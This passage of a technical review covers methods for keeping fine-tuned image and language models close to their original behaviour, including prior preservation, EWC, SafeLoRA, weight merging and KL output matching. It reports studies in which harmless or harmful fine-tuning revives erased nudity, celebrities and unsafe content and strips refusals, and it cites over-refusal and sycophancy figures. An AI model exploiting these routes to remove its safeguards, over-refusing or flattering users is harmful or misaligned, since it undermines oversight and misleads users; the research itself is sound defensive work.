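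The team also looked for changes in appearance that a classifier would miss. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of 19 prompts, mostly everyday scenes such as a beach or a highway. The KID was 0.01 between two batches from the original model and 1.41 between the original and the DreamBooth models. Drift correction cut the latter to 0.27. It reduced the colour change proportionally less, lowering the drift score from 0.56 to 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the original against itself. Part of the colour change came from the backgrounds of the training photographs, which tinted pictures of unrelated things. When 24 people compared pictures from the two kinds of customised model with the original's, they judged the drift-corrected one closer 66% of the time.

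Laria and colleagues gave drift correction a weight of 10 and the prior term a weight of 1, so some of the gain may come from the stronger weight rather than the better target. The toy model can't separate these explanations, since both terms would hold $s$ at 0 and neither would restrain $v$. If the target does matter, a plausible reason is that the frozen model's prediction carries more information than a random draw of noise. Matching it at every noise level constrains more of the network's behaviour than reproducing a few hundred pictures does.

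*SingleInsert* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a method that learns a subject from one photograph, had already used a "semantic loss" of the same kind. It adds noise to the photograph, gives both the frozen model and the model in training the plain class prompt, such as "face", and penalises the difference between their outputs. This needs no class pictures, which saves the time of generating them. *SingleInsert* followed complicated editing prompts successfully 82.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for DreamBooth. It also separates the subject from its background during training, so the improvement can't be credited to the semantic loss alone.

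Another option is to rehearse more classes. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) tested this while removing unwanted content from a model, rather than adding a subject. The researchers rehearsed only 40 of 80 concepts during the removal. Afterwards, pictures of the other 40 matched their prompts almost as well as before. Rehearsing many concepts can evidently help protect others that were not rehearsed. The researchers measured the match with a CLIP score, however, which would miss most changes in colour or style, and all 80 concepts were ordinary and harmless.

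### Suppressed content comes back

Image generators learn from web pictures, some of which show nudity or violence. After the main training, developers often fine-tune the model or edit its weights directly so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. It resembles the training that teaches a language model to refuse, and harmless customisation can undo both in much the same way.

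Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, a method that trains the model to steer away from a concept when prompted for it. They then fine-tuned the model on Pokémon pictures, which contain no people. When both the safety training and the customisation used LoRA, the share of test pictures that a classifier marked as unsafe rose about fivefold, from 3.9% to 20.0%. For the original model, with no safety training, the figure was 73.6%, so most of the suppression survived.

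The result depended on the training method. When the safety training had changed all the weights and the customisation used LoRA, the unsafe share fell only slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When both stages changed all the weights, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. Kim and colleagues suggest that LoRA safety training breaks down more because it removes the unsafe content more aggressively. Another possibility is that one low-rank change can easily cancel another, but cannot cancel a change spread over every weight.

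FLUX.1, a newer commercial-grade model, showed a similar effect with signatures. Before customisation, it put a signature on only 3% of portraits, even when the prompt described them as signed by the artist. After 2,000 training steps on the Pokémon pictures, which have no signatures, it put one on 25%. The model could not have learned to add signatures from the new data, so it must already have had the ability.

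How much erased content returns also depends on the erasure method. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each resulting model on harmless pictures from the same broad area. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of generated pictures that showed an erased celebrity or unsafe content before and after fine-tuning, for four of the methods.

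| Erasure method | Erased celebrities | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 65% → 67% |

UCE, which computes its edit to the text-handling layers with a formula instead of gradient training, suppresses celebrities effectively, and that suppression survives fine-tuning. Its performance on unsafe content also seems to change little, but 65% of the pictures were still unsafe before fine-tuning, so there was little suppression to undo.

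Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear diffusion model, some of the erased content must return whenever the gradient of the new training overlaps at all with the directions in which erasure changed the weights. The coefficient 0.3 in the toy model plays a similar role, since learning the dog leaves the forest unchanged only if the coefficient is exactly zero.

Evidence from human raters is less clear. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UCE to suppress unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4, customised the edited model on anime pictures, and had people judge the output for 50 risky prompts. UCE had cut the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2. After customisation, there were 8 with full fine-tuning, 11 with LoRA and 5 with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

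But Stable Diffusion's built-in filter replaces pictures it considers unsafe with black ones, and the count of unsafe pictures left these out. The filter blocked 7 pictures from the edited model, 4 after LoRA training and none after full fine-tuning or DoRA. Adding the blocked pictures to the unsafe ones gives 9 for the edited model, 8 after full fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, so only LoRA raised the total. The filter makes mistakes, so the true number may lie between the two counts. He and colleagues also tested FLUX, where the filter blocked nothing and the number of unsafe pictures rose from 3 to 7 out of 50.

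### Taking the safety module off during training

Kim and colleagues argue that training on pictures of Pokémon brings back nudity because customisation first undoes the suppression and only then learns the new style. In their runs, the share of unsafe images rose steeply in the early steps, while the images took on the look of the training data more slowly. With very small training sets, the suppression failed even sooner, then partly recovered as the model overfitted.

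They tested the idea with arithmetic on the weights. Let $W_0$ be the original weights, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ the LoRA change from safety training and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ the LoRA change from customisation on top of it. Subtracting $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ from $W_0$ reverses the safety training, and the resulting model produced explicit pictures even for a mild prompt. Subtracting $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ from $W_0$ made the model somewhat less likely to produce nudity, even when the prompt called for it, although this should only have reversed what the model learned from Pokémon. So $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ seems to contain something like the safety change with its sign flipped. The evidence is sample pictures for a few prompts, but it is consistent with the timing.

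A likely reason is that the suppressed model is slightly worse at drawing in general. Moving back towards the original weights then lowers the loss on almost any pictures, including harmless ones, and gradient descent makes that easy improvement first.

If so, the solution is to give the training nothing to undo. Kim and colleagues call their version Modular LoRA:

1. Train the safety LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, on the original model.
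2. Detach it and train the customisation LoRA, $\Delta W^{*}_{\text{ft}}$, on the original weights alone.
3. Add both to the original weights whenever the model generates pictures, so that it runs on $W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W^{*}_{\text{ft}}$.

They compared this with ordinary LoRA customisation on three sets of cartoon pictures, from Pokémon, the manga Naruto and the anime art site Danbooru. They screened all three to exclude nudity, though some Danbooru pictures were suggestive. The table shows the share of pictures with unwanted content, averaged over the three sets. SDD is another erasure method, and "harm" covers other harmful images.

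| Suppressed content | Before customisation | Ordinary LoRA | Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, by ESD | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Nudity, by SDD | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Harm, by ESD | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.7% |

Modular LoRA prevented most of the loss in every row. The classifiers often make mistakes, such as taking a ball or a piece of fruit for a breast, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. Some leakage remained when the new pictures were closer to the suppressed content. With ESD, nudity rose from 4.5% to 8.5% after training on Danbooru with Modular LoRA, and to 25.3% with ordinary LoRA.

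This method keeps the safety change in a separate file that customisation never touches, rather than rehearsing old behaviour or penalising change as DreamBooth and drift correction do. It relies on the safety change and the customisation adding together without interfering, which worked for cartoon styles but isn't guaranteed to work for other data. The developer must also have made the safety change as a detachable module, and somebody has to reattach it. Kim and colleagues describe the method as an intermediate solution.

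### Has anyone tested the prior term as a safeguard?

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether class-prior preservation keeps suppressed content suppressed. A simple experiment would be to customise a safety-trained image model on a few photographs, with and without class pictures, and count how much unwanted content returns in each case.

Several studies come close to testing the effect of the prior term. Kim and colleagues ran DreamBooth on five photographs of a sneaker, once with a safety LoRA attached and once without. They then added each customisation LoRA to the original model, without the safety LoRA, and gave it an explicit prompt. With the customisation LoRA trained with the safety LoRA attached, 62% of the pictures were harmful, compared with 32% for the other. This supports their account of what customisation learns, but they did not compare runs with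 and without the prior term.

He and colleagues edited the model to draw a more even mix of men and women in six jobs, then measured how much DreamBooth and three other methods shifted the ratio. DreamBooth shifted it by 0.057 on average, and the others by 0.115 each. The smaller shift may not be due to the prior term, because DreamBooth trained on a few photographs of objects and pets, while the others trained on 1,220 anime pictures. The researchers did not test DreamBooth on unsafe content.

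*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used DreamBooth, among other methods, to revive erased objects deliberately, and found that they returned in high quality after little training. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) does use a prior preservation loss inside a safety method, but for the opposite purpose. It makes a model hard to retrain on harmful content by damaging the model's internal representation of that content. The prior preservation loss, computed on 500 generated pictures of safe things for each object, stops the damage from spreading to harmless pictures.

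Rehearsing one class prevented about two-thirds of the average loss on CIFAR10, so the prior term might also help a little to keep suppressed content suppressed. But pictures of ordinary dogs don't show how the safe model responds to a request for nudity, and training can still move the weights back towards their original values in directions that rehearsing dogs doesn't constrain. It would be more direct to rehearse the suppressed prompts themselves, using the harmless pictures that the safety-trained model generates for them, or to apply drift correction on those prompts with the safety-trained model as the frozen copy.

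## Keeping weights close to the starting model

DreamBooth's prior term and drift correction protect behaviour on the prompts that someone chose to rehearse, whereas weight anchoring penalises or limits how far the weights move from the reference model's. It relies on the premise, only partly true, that a model whose weights have barely moved will behave much as before, even on requests that nobody thought to test. Preserving behaviour this broadly would be valuable for alignment, because nobody can list every prompt on which a model ought to behave well.

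### The squared-distance penalty

The simplest version adds the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones to the loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight of the model in training, $\theta_i^*$ is the same weight in the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\lambda(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$, so it pulls each weight back towards its reference value in proportion to how far the weight has moved. The method needs a copy of the old weights but no examples of the old behaviour.

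The penalty for changing a weight by a given amount is the same for every weight, though some weights matter much more than others. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried this penalty on scrambled digits, the network forgot the first scrambling pattern much less but could not learn the second properly, because the penalty also held back weights that the first pattern hardly used.

### Elastic weight consolidation

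Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), gives each spring its own stiffness $F_i$:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

$F_i$ estimates how important the weight is to the old behaviour, and is taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one runs the reference model on examples of the old behaviour, takes the gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, and averages the squared gradients. $F_i$ is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect those probabilities.

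The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that training looks for the most probable weights given the data, first for an old task A and then for a new task B. Then

$$\log p(\theta\mid A,B)=\log p(B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid A)-\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second contains everything the old data imply about the weights. It is too complicated to compute for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for important weights and wide for the rest. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the penalty.

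A small example shows the benefit. Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task would like both to be 1, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ for each. The penalty on each is $\tfrac12F\theta^2$. The sum is smallest where $(\theta-1)+F\theta=0$, which gives

$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+F}$$

A weight with $F=10$ settles at 0.09 and one with $F=0.1$ at 0.91, so most of the change is in the unimportant weight. If $\tfrac12F\theta^2$ is also the true damage to the old behaviour, we can compare EWC with a plain penalty tuned to allow the same damage.

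| Method | Weight with $F=10$ | Weight with $F=0.1$ | Damage to old behaviour | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Plain penalty | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

For the same damage, EWC achieves 58% of the possible improvement on the new task, and the plain penalty 24%.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in a real language model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics with LoRA and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and science. They compared a plain penalty on the LoRA weights with a Fisher-weighted one. They tested each penalty at two settings, one that favoured learning and one that favoured retention.

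| Penalty | Setting favours | Old abilities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Plain | learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Fisher-weighted | learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Plain | retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Fisher-weighted | retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |

The two penalties perform about equally at weaker settings. Weighting by the importance estimates helps when the penalty is strong: the unweighted penalty lowers the mathematics score by 6.4 points, and the weighted one lowers it by 0.8. Mathematics scores varied by a few points between runs, so only the larger gap, under the strong penalty, is meaningful.

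One batch of examples from each of the three tests was enough to estimate $F$, but Sliwa and colleagues later measured forgetting with the same kinds of question. To protect refusals, a developer would need to estimate $F$ on harmful requests and refusals, because commonsense questions may barely involve the weights that refusals depend on. EWC therefore still requires someone to choose prompts, but before training rather than during it.

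EWC also penalises each weight's change separately, so it ignores how the changes combine. Suppose changing the weights by $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ damages the old behaviour by $\tfrac12F(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_n)^2$. If all $n$ weights change by $\delta$, the damage is $\tfrac12Fn^2\delta^2$, but EWC's penalty is only $\tfrac12Fn\delta^2$. With a thousand weights, the penalty is a thousand times too small.

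Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw signs of such underestimation when they trained a network on a single Atari game and then added noise to its weights, only in directions that the Fisher information rated as irrelevant. The noise should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as noise that also changed the important weights, though by less than the others. Refusals may be especially prone to this problem. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), safety behaviour is spread over directions that combine many weights, and freezing a fraction of the individual weights does not preserve it adequately.

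### What LoRA's low rank limits

LoRA resembles weight anchoring in that it leaves the original weights frozen. With rank $r$, the added matrix $BA$ depends on only $r$ combinations of the layer's inputs and can change the output in only $r$ independent directions. But the rank does not limit how large the change is or which prompts trigger it.

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals even when changes to the weights are tightly restricted. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) set the rank to 1, fixed $A$ at random values and trained only $B$ on harmful examples. The model learned to give harmful answers in every trial, regardless of the random values in $A$.

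LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models instruction-tuned on code averaged 0.509 on general-knowledge tests with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning. LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, a small language model, was trained on several tasks in turn and forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. However, its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

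Learning less only partly explains why LoRA forgets less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task, and LoRA still generally forgot less than full fine-tuning. With a high learning rate, however, it forgot more. It also did worse when the team trained a model on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA change into the weights before starting the next task, and the lowest ranks did worst.

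"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traces much of the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%.

Lowering the adapter's rank does not reliably reduce forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when the old and new tasks use well-separated directions. The gradients concentrated in about one direction whatever the nominal rank. On real benchmarks, forgetting was only approximately independent of rank.

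LoRA's changes may also be concentrated where they affect safety. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, but concentrates the shift in places such as the openings of sentences. The first few words of an answer often determine whether it is a refusal, so a small average shift could still have a large effect on safety.

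### SafeLoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to remove the unsafe part of a LoRA change after training. Their method needs no data, but it does need an aligned model and an unaligned version of it, such as Meta's chat and base models. It treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: $V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}}$.
2. Build a projection from the difference: $\hat C=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$. Multiplying an update by $\hat C$ keeps only the part that lies in directions present in $V$.
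3. Project the LoRA update $\Delta W$ to get $\hat C\Delta W$, and compute the cosine similarity between the two.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, use the projected update. Otherwise keep the original one.

Suppose an update has two numbers, $(3,4)$, and $V$ covers only the first direction. The projected update is $(3,0)$ and the similarity is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the update unchanged, while a threshold of 0.7 would replace it with $(3,0)$.

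In practice Hsu and colleagues use $C=VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which is about 250 times faster to compute. Here $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to summarise dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.35, the method projected 7 of the 64 updates. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score, which was 34% before customisation, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so harmless evasions could count as successes.

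The method assumes that $V$ captures alignment, but $V$ contains everything that separates a chat model from a base model, including the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A projection also keeps movement in both directions along $V$. An update of $-V$, which would remove the alignment, has a similarity of 1 under the exact formula, so the method would leave it unchanged.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest directions in $V$. This made mathematics training more useful, and harmful training more harmful, than keeping only the part along random directions. They then trained on data that was four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful, and removed the same directions from the update. Harmfulness fell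 about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics performance fell faster. Any change along the strongest directions in $V$ therefore seems to have a large effect, good or bad.

SafeLoRA probably works as well as it does partly because the fast formula shrinks updates as well as redirecting them. The eigenvalues of $C$, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, add up to $\lVert V\rVert_F$. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, they average $\lVert V\rVert_F/4{,}096$. This is very small unless the two models are far apart, so projecting a layer would nearly delete its update.

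The published results fit this explanation. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on purely harmful data and projected every layer, the attack success rate was 3.03%, the same as the original model's, and a general quality score was 6.34, compared with the original's 6.31. They got much the same results with a different $V$, built from a chat model whose safeguards they had removed. This could mean that both differences capture safety, or that the contents of $V$ hardly matter.

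In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) applied SafeLoRA after training Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in turn. The table shows averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on deliberately difficult requests.

| Llama 3 8B | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Customised | 38.3% | 11.1% |
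| Customised, with SafeLoRA | 20.3% | 43.7% |

On both measures, SafeLoRA moved the model slightly more than halfway back to the original. Over-refusal therefore rose because the original model also over-refused. Mistral 7B, which already answered 52.1% of the harmful requests before customisation, did not benefit at the same threshold of 0.5. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado projected every layer in one of the Mistral runs, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original rate. They did not measure task performance after projection, so it is unknown how much of the customisation was lost. The loss was small in the dialogue experiment, probably because the method projected so few layers.

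### Refusals and sycophancy

The assumption about $V$ is most plausible for refusals. Base models rarely refuse and chat models often do, so the difference between them must contain whatever produces refusals, which may be fairly compact. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite earlier work on 13 open models in which removing a single direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals, though later studies found several directions. The direction also seems to survive customisation. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes restoring safety by writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights of customised versions, without further training.

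Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a harder case. Human raters sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the training that makes a model helpful and honest can also make it more sycophantic. $V$ would then include that sycophancy, and an update that made the model more sycophantic might resemble $V$ closely enough to pass the similarity test. Hsu and colleagues measured responses to harmful requests and task performance but not sycophancy, so this objection is untested.

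### Averaging and merging

A developer can also customise a model freely and then move its weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_\alpha=\theta^*+\alpha(\theta_{\text{custom}}-\theta^*)$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the customised model, and with $\alpha=0$ the original. The developer can try several values of $\alpha$ without any further training.

In the example with two weights, $\alpha=0.5$ puts both at 0.5. The damage falls from 5.05 to 1.26 and the new task's loss rises from 0 to 0.25, so averaging removes three-quarters of the damage and keeps three-quarters of the learning. This works because both losses are quadratic, so the first steps back from the customised model remove a lot of damage and raise the new task's loss only slightly. But averaging treats every weight alike, and in this example it reaches exactly the same points as the plain squared-distance penalty, so EWC would do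 better.

Developers who want to preserve refusals should also average with the aligned model rather than its pretrained base. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers averaged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their respective base models. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, but that test measures knowledge, not whether the model would help someone misuse it. The paper argues that such a mixture must be at least as safe as the base model, but this isn't guaranteed, because the average of two networks can behave unlike either.

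*MagMax* (2024) introduced a rule that chooses between changes instead of averaging them. The model first learns the tasks in sequence. For each weight, the rule then compares the total changes from the base model after each task and keeps the one largest in size, whether positive or negative. Alssum and colleagues applied it with safety training as the first task and customisation as the second. Suppose three weights change by $(0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.2)$ after safety training and by $(0.3,\,-0.4,\,-0.6)$ after customisation, both measured from the base model. The merged change is $(0.5,\,-0.4,\,-0.6)$, which the method multiplies by a scaling factor and adds to the base weights.

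The rule restores the first weight, where customisation had partly undone the safety training, but not the third, where customisation reversed the safety change and went further. Large changes are also not always important, and *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) criticises the rule for ignoring how much each task matters to the user. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, MagMax reduced harmful answers after all three harmless customisations but lowered performance on the new tasks, most of all in coding.

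Other methods merge more selectively. *SafeMERGE* (2025) uses a similarity test like SafeLoRA's to choose which layers to merge with a safer model. *EnchTable* (2025) adds a safety change to the customised model, scaling it down where it would interfere with the new task.

### Does a small movement mean a small change?

A model's output probabilities depend continuously on its weights, so a small enough change to the weights has a small effect on the outputs. How small the change must be depends on its direction. In the example with two weights, moving the important one by 0.1 does as much damage as moving the unimportant one by 1. A plain distance limit that guaranteed safety would have to be tight enough for the most sensitive direction, which would prevent most learning in the others.

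Lu and colleagues tested the premise by training a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to the original. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful rose from 8% to 73%, while the weights' distance from the original fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary training on harmless data moved the weights by more than 2, so the dangerous model was closer to the original than the harmlessly trained one. Limiting the drift of internal representations also failed, with harmful answers rising from 12% to 59% while the drift stayed nearly constant.

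This test was deliberately hard, because every harmful example pushed the weights towards a way around the limit. Accidental loss of safety may be easier to prevent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. Safety held up under moderate drift and fell mainly after the weights had moved far in particular "danger" directions. A distance limit could keep such a model inside the safe region if the developer knew how far that region extended.

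Even keeping a customised model perfectly close to the original preserves only what the original had. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the internal refusal direction of customised Mistral models with that of the original. A model trained to match the original's outputs kept the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976, but answered 46.7% of harmful requests. A model trained on sample refusals had a similarity of 0.718 and answered 1.0% of them.

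## Keeping outputs close to the starting model

Output matching lets the weights move but directly penalises changes in the model's answers, which weight anchoring controls only indirectly. At each position in a text, the training program compares the customised model's probabilities for the next token with the reference model's, usually by computing the KL divergence. How well output matching protects refusals depends heavily on the prompts chosen for the comparison.

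### KL divergence and its two directions

For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, the divergence measured from $p$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model refused a certain request for malware 99% of the time before customisation and refuses it 60% of the time afterwards. If refusing and complying are the only outcomes, then

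$$D(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.60}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.40}=0.46$$

$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.99}+0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.01}=1.18$$

The results differ because each sum weights the outcomes by the probabilities of the model it starts from. Compliance has become 40 times as likely, but its weight is only 0.01 in the sum that starts from the old model, compared with 0.40 in the sum that starts from the new one.

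Divergence measured from the old model mainly penalises dropping things that the old model often did, while divergence measured from the new model mainly penalises doing things that the old model hardly ever did. Researchers usually call the first forward KL and the second reverse KL. If the old model had complied only once in a million times, the forward KL would be 0.51, barely more than before, while the reverse KL would be 4.85.

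The new-model direction therefore seems better at catching harmful answers that used to be very rare, but measuring it over whole answers requires fresh text from the changing model throughout training. Most of the penalties described below use the old-model direction, which needs only text that the reference model wrote beforehand.

### The loss, and a cheap way to compute it

The training loss adds the divergence to the ordinary loss on the new data:

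$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\sum_t D\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $P$ is the collection of prompts $x$ and answers $y$ used for the comparison, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With LoRA, the loss doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because the original weights stay frozen. Each training step can run the text through the model twice, once with the LoRA adapter switched off to get the reference probabilities and once with it on. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, obtain the frozen model's scores alongside the adapted model's in this way. The extra pass computes no gradients, so it increases the computation per step by at most about half.

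This shortcut can fail when a developer customises a model more than once. If they merge one adapter into the weights before training the next, switching off the new adapter gives the previously customised model rather than the original. The penalty then preserves any damage from the earlier customisation.

### Learning without Forgetting

The same idea appeared in image recognition years before anyone applied it to refusals. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach a trained image classifier new categories without access to its original training pictures. Their method has three steps:

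1. Show the original network every new picture and record the probabilities it gives to the old categories.
2. Add outputs for the new categories and train only those, with the rest of the network frozen.
3. Train the whole network to predict the new labels and, on the same pictures, to reproduce the recorded probabilities.

Before comparing probabilities, Li and Hoiem flatten them by taking the square root of each and rescaling the results to add up to one. This turns 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09, so unlikely categories count for more. Other reasonable losses worked about as well.

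The choice of pictures mattered more. The table shows a network's accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, after the network learned a new task. Its accuracy before was 57.0%. Joint training also used the original ImageNet pictures and labels, so its result is a rough upper limit on how much accuracy a method without them could preserve.

| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
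|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Bird species | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Learning without Forgetting prevented more than half of the loss from learning objects or birds, but only about a quarter of the loss from learning digits. Pictures of objects resemble those in ImageNet, so matching the old network's outputs on them helps preserve much of what it had learned, but its outputs for a handwritten 7 contain very little information about how it recognises a dog.

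Li and Hoiem also compared their output-matching method with Less Forgetting Learning, which keeps the values in the last hidden layer close to the old ones and freezes the old output layer. After learning the birds, the network trained with Less Forgetting Learning scored 52.8% on ImageNet and 55.1% on birds, while the one trained with output matching scored 54.7% and 57.7%. When the starting network had been trained to recognise scenes, however, Less Forgetting Learning retained slightly more of the old performance. *RefusalGuard* applies the hidden-layer idea to refusals by keeping the parts of the internal representation that refusals depend on stable while the new task changes the rest. Attacks on the resulting model succeed at rates comparable to those on the original.

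### Which prompts the penalty covers

Customisation often resembles the experiment with digits. An insurance company's data may contain thousands of questions about policies and none about malware. A developer who adds a KL penalty might compute it on the company's own data or on separate safety prompts. These are very different safeguards, although papers often call both KL regularisation.

Suppose two customised models give identical answers to every insurance question, but one refuses requests for malware 99% of the time and the other 60%. If the company's data contain no such requests, a penalty computed on those data is the same for both models, however large $\lambda$ is, so the loss does not favour the safer one. A penalty computed on malware requests would be zero for the model that still refuses 99% of the time, as the starting model did, and 0.46 nats per request for the other.

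A penalty on the company's data can still help indirectly. Holding the insurance answers steady may also limit changes to weights that refusals depend on, much as rehearsing "a dog" prevented some of the damage to other classes in image generators. But that depends on how the two behaviours happen to share weights, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Safety prompts need the same care. Matching outputs only on harmful requests does nothing to prevent over-refusal, so the collection should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also wouldn't preserve honesty or resistance to sycophancy, which need their own prompts. The developer also has to decide which text to compare the models on, and the reference model's own answers to the prompts are an obvious choice.

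### Training on the reference model's own answers

Once a developer has those answers, a simpler option is to train on them as ordinary examples. This is self-generated replay, a sampled form of output matching.

Let the reference model write an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The customised model's expected loss on that answer is $-\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\ln p_{\text{ref}}$ inside the sum gives

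$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\underbrace{\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}}_{D(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)}\;\underbrace{-\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}\ln p_{\text{ref}}}_{\text{entropy of }p_{\text{ref}}}$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so both objectives have the same gradient on average. In the malware example, the expected loss of 0.515 is the sum of a divergence of 0.459 and an entropy of 0.056. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for supervised training in general, where the target is the distribution the training answers came from.

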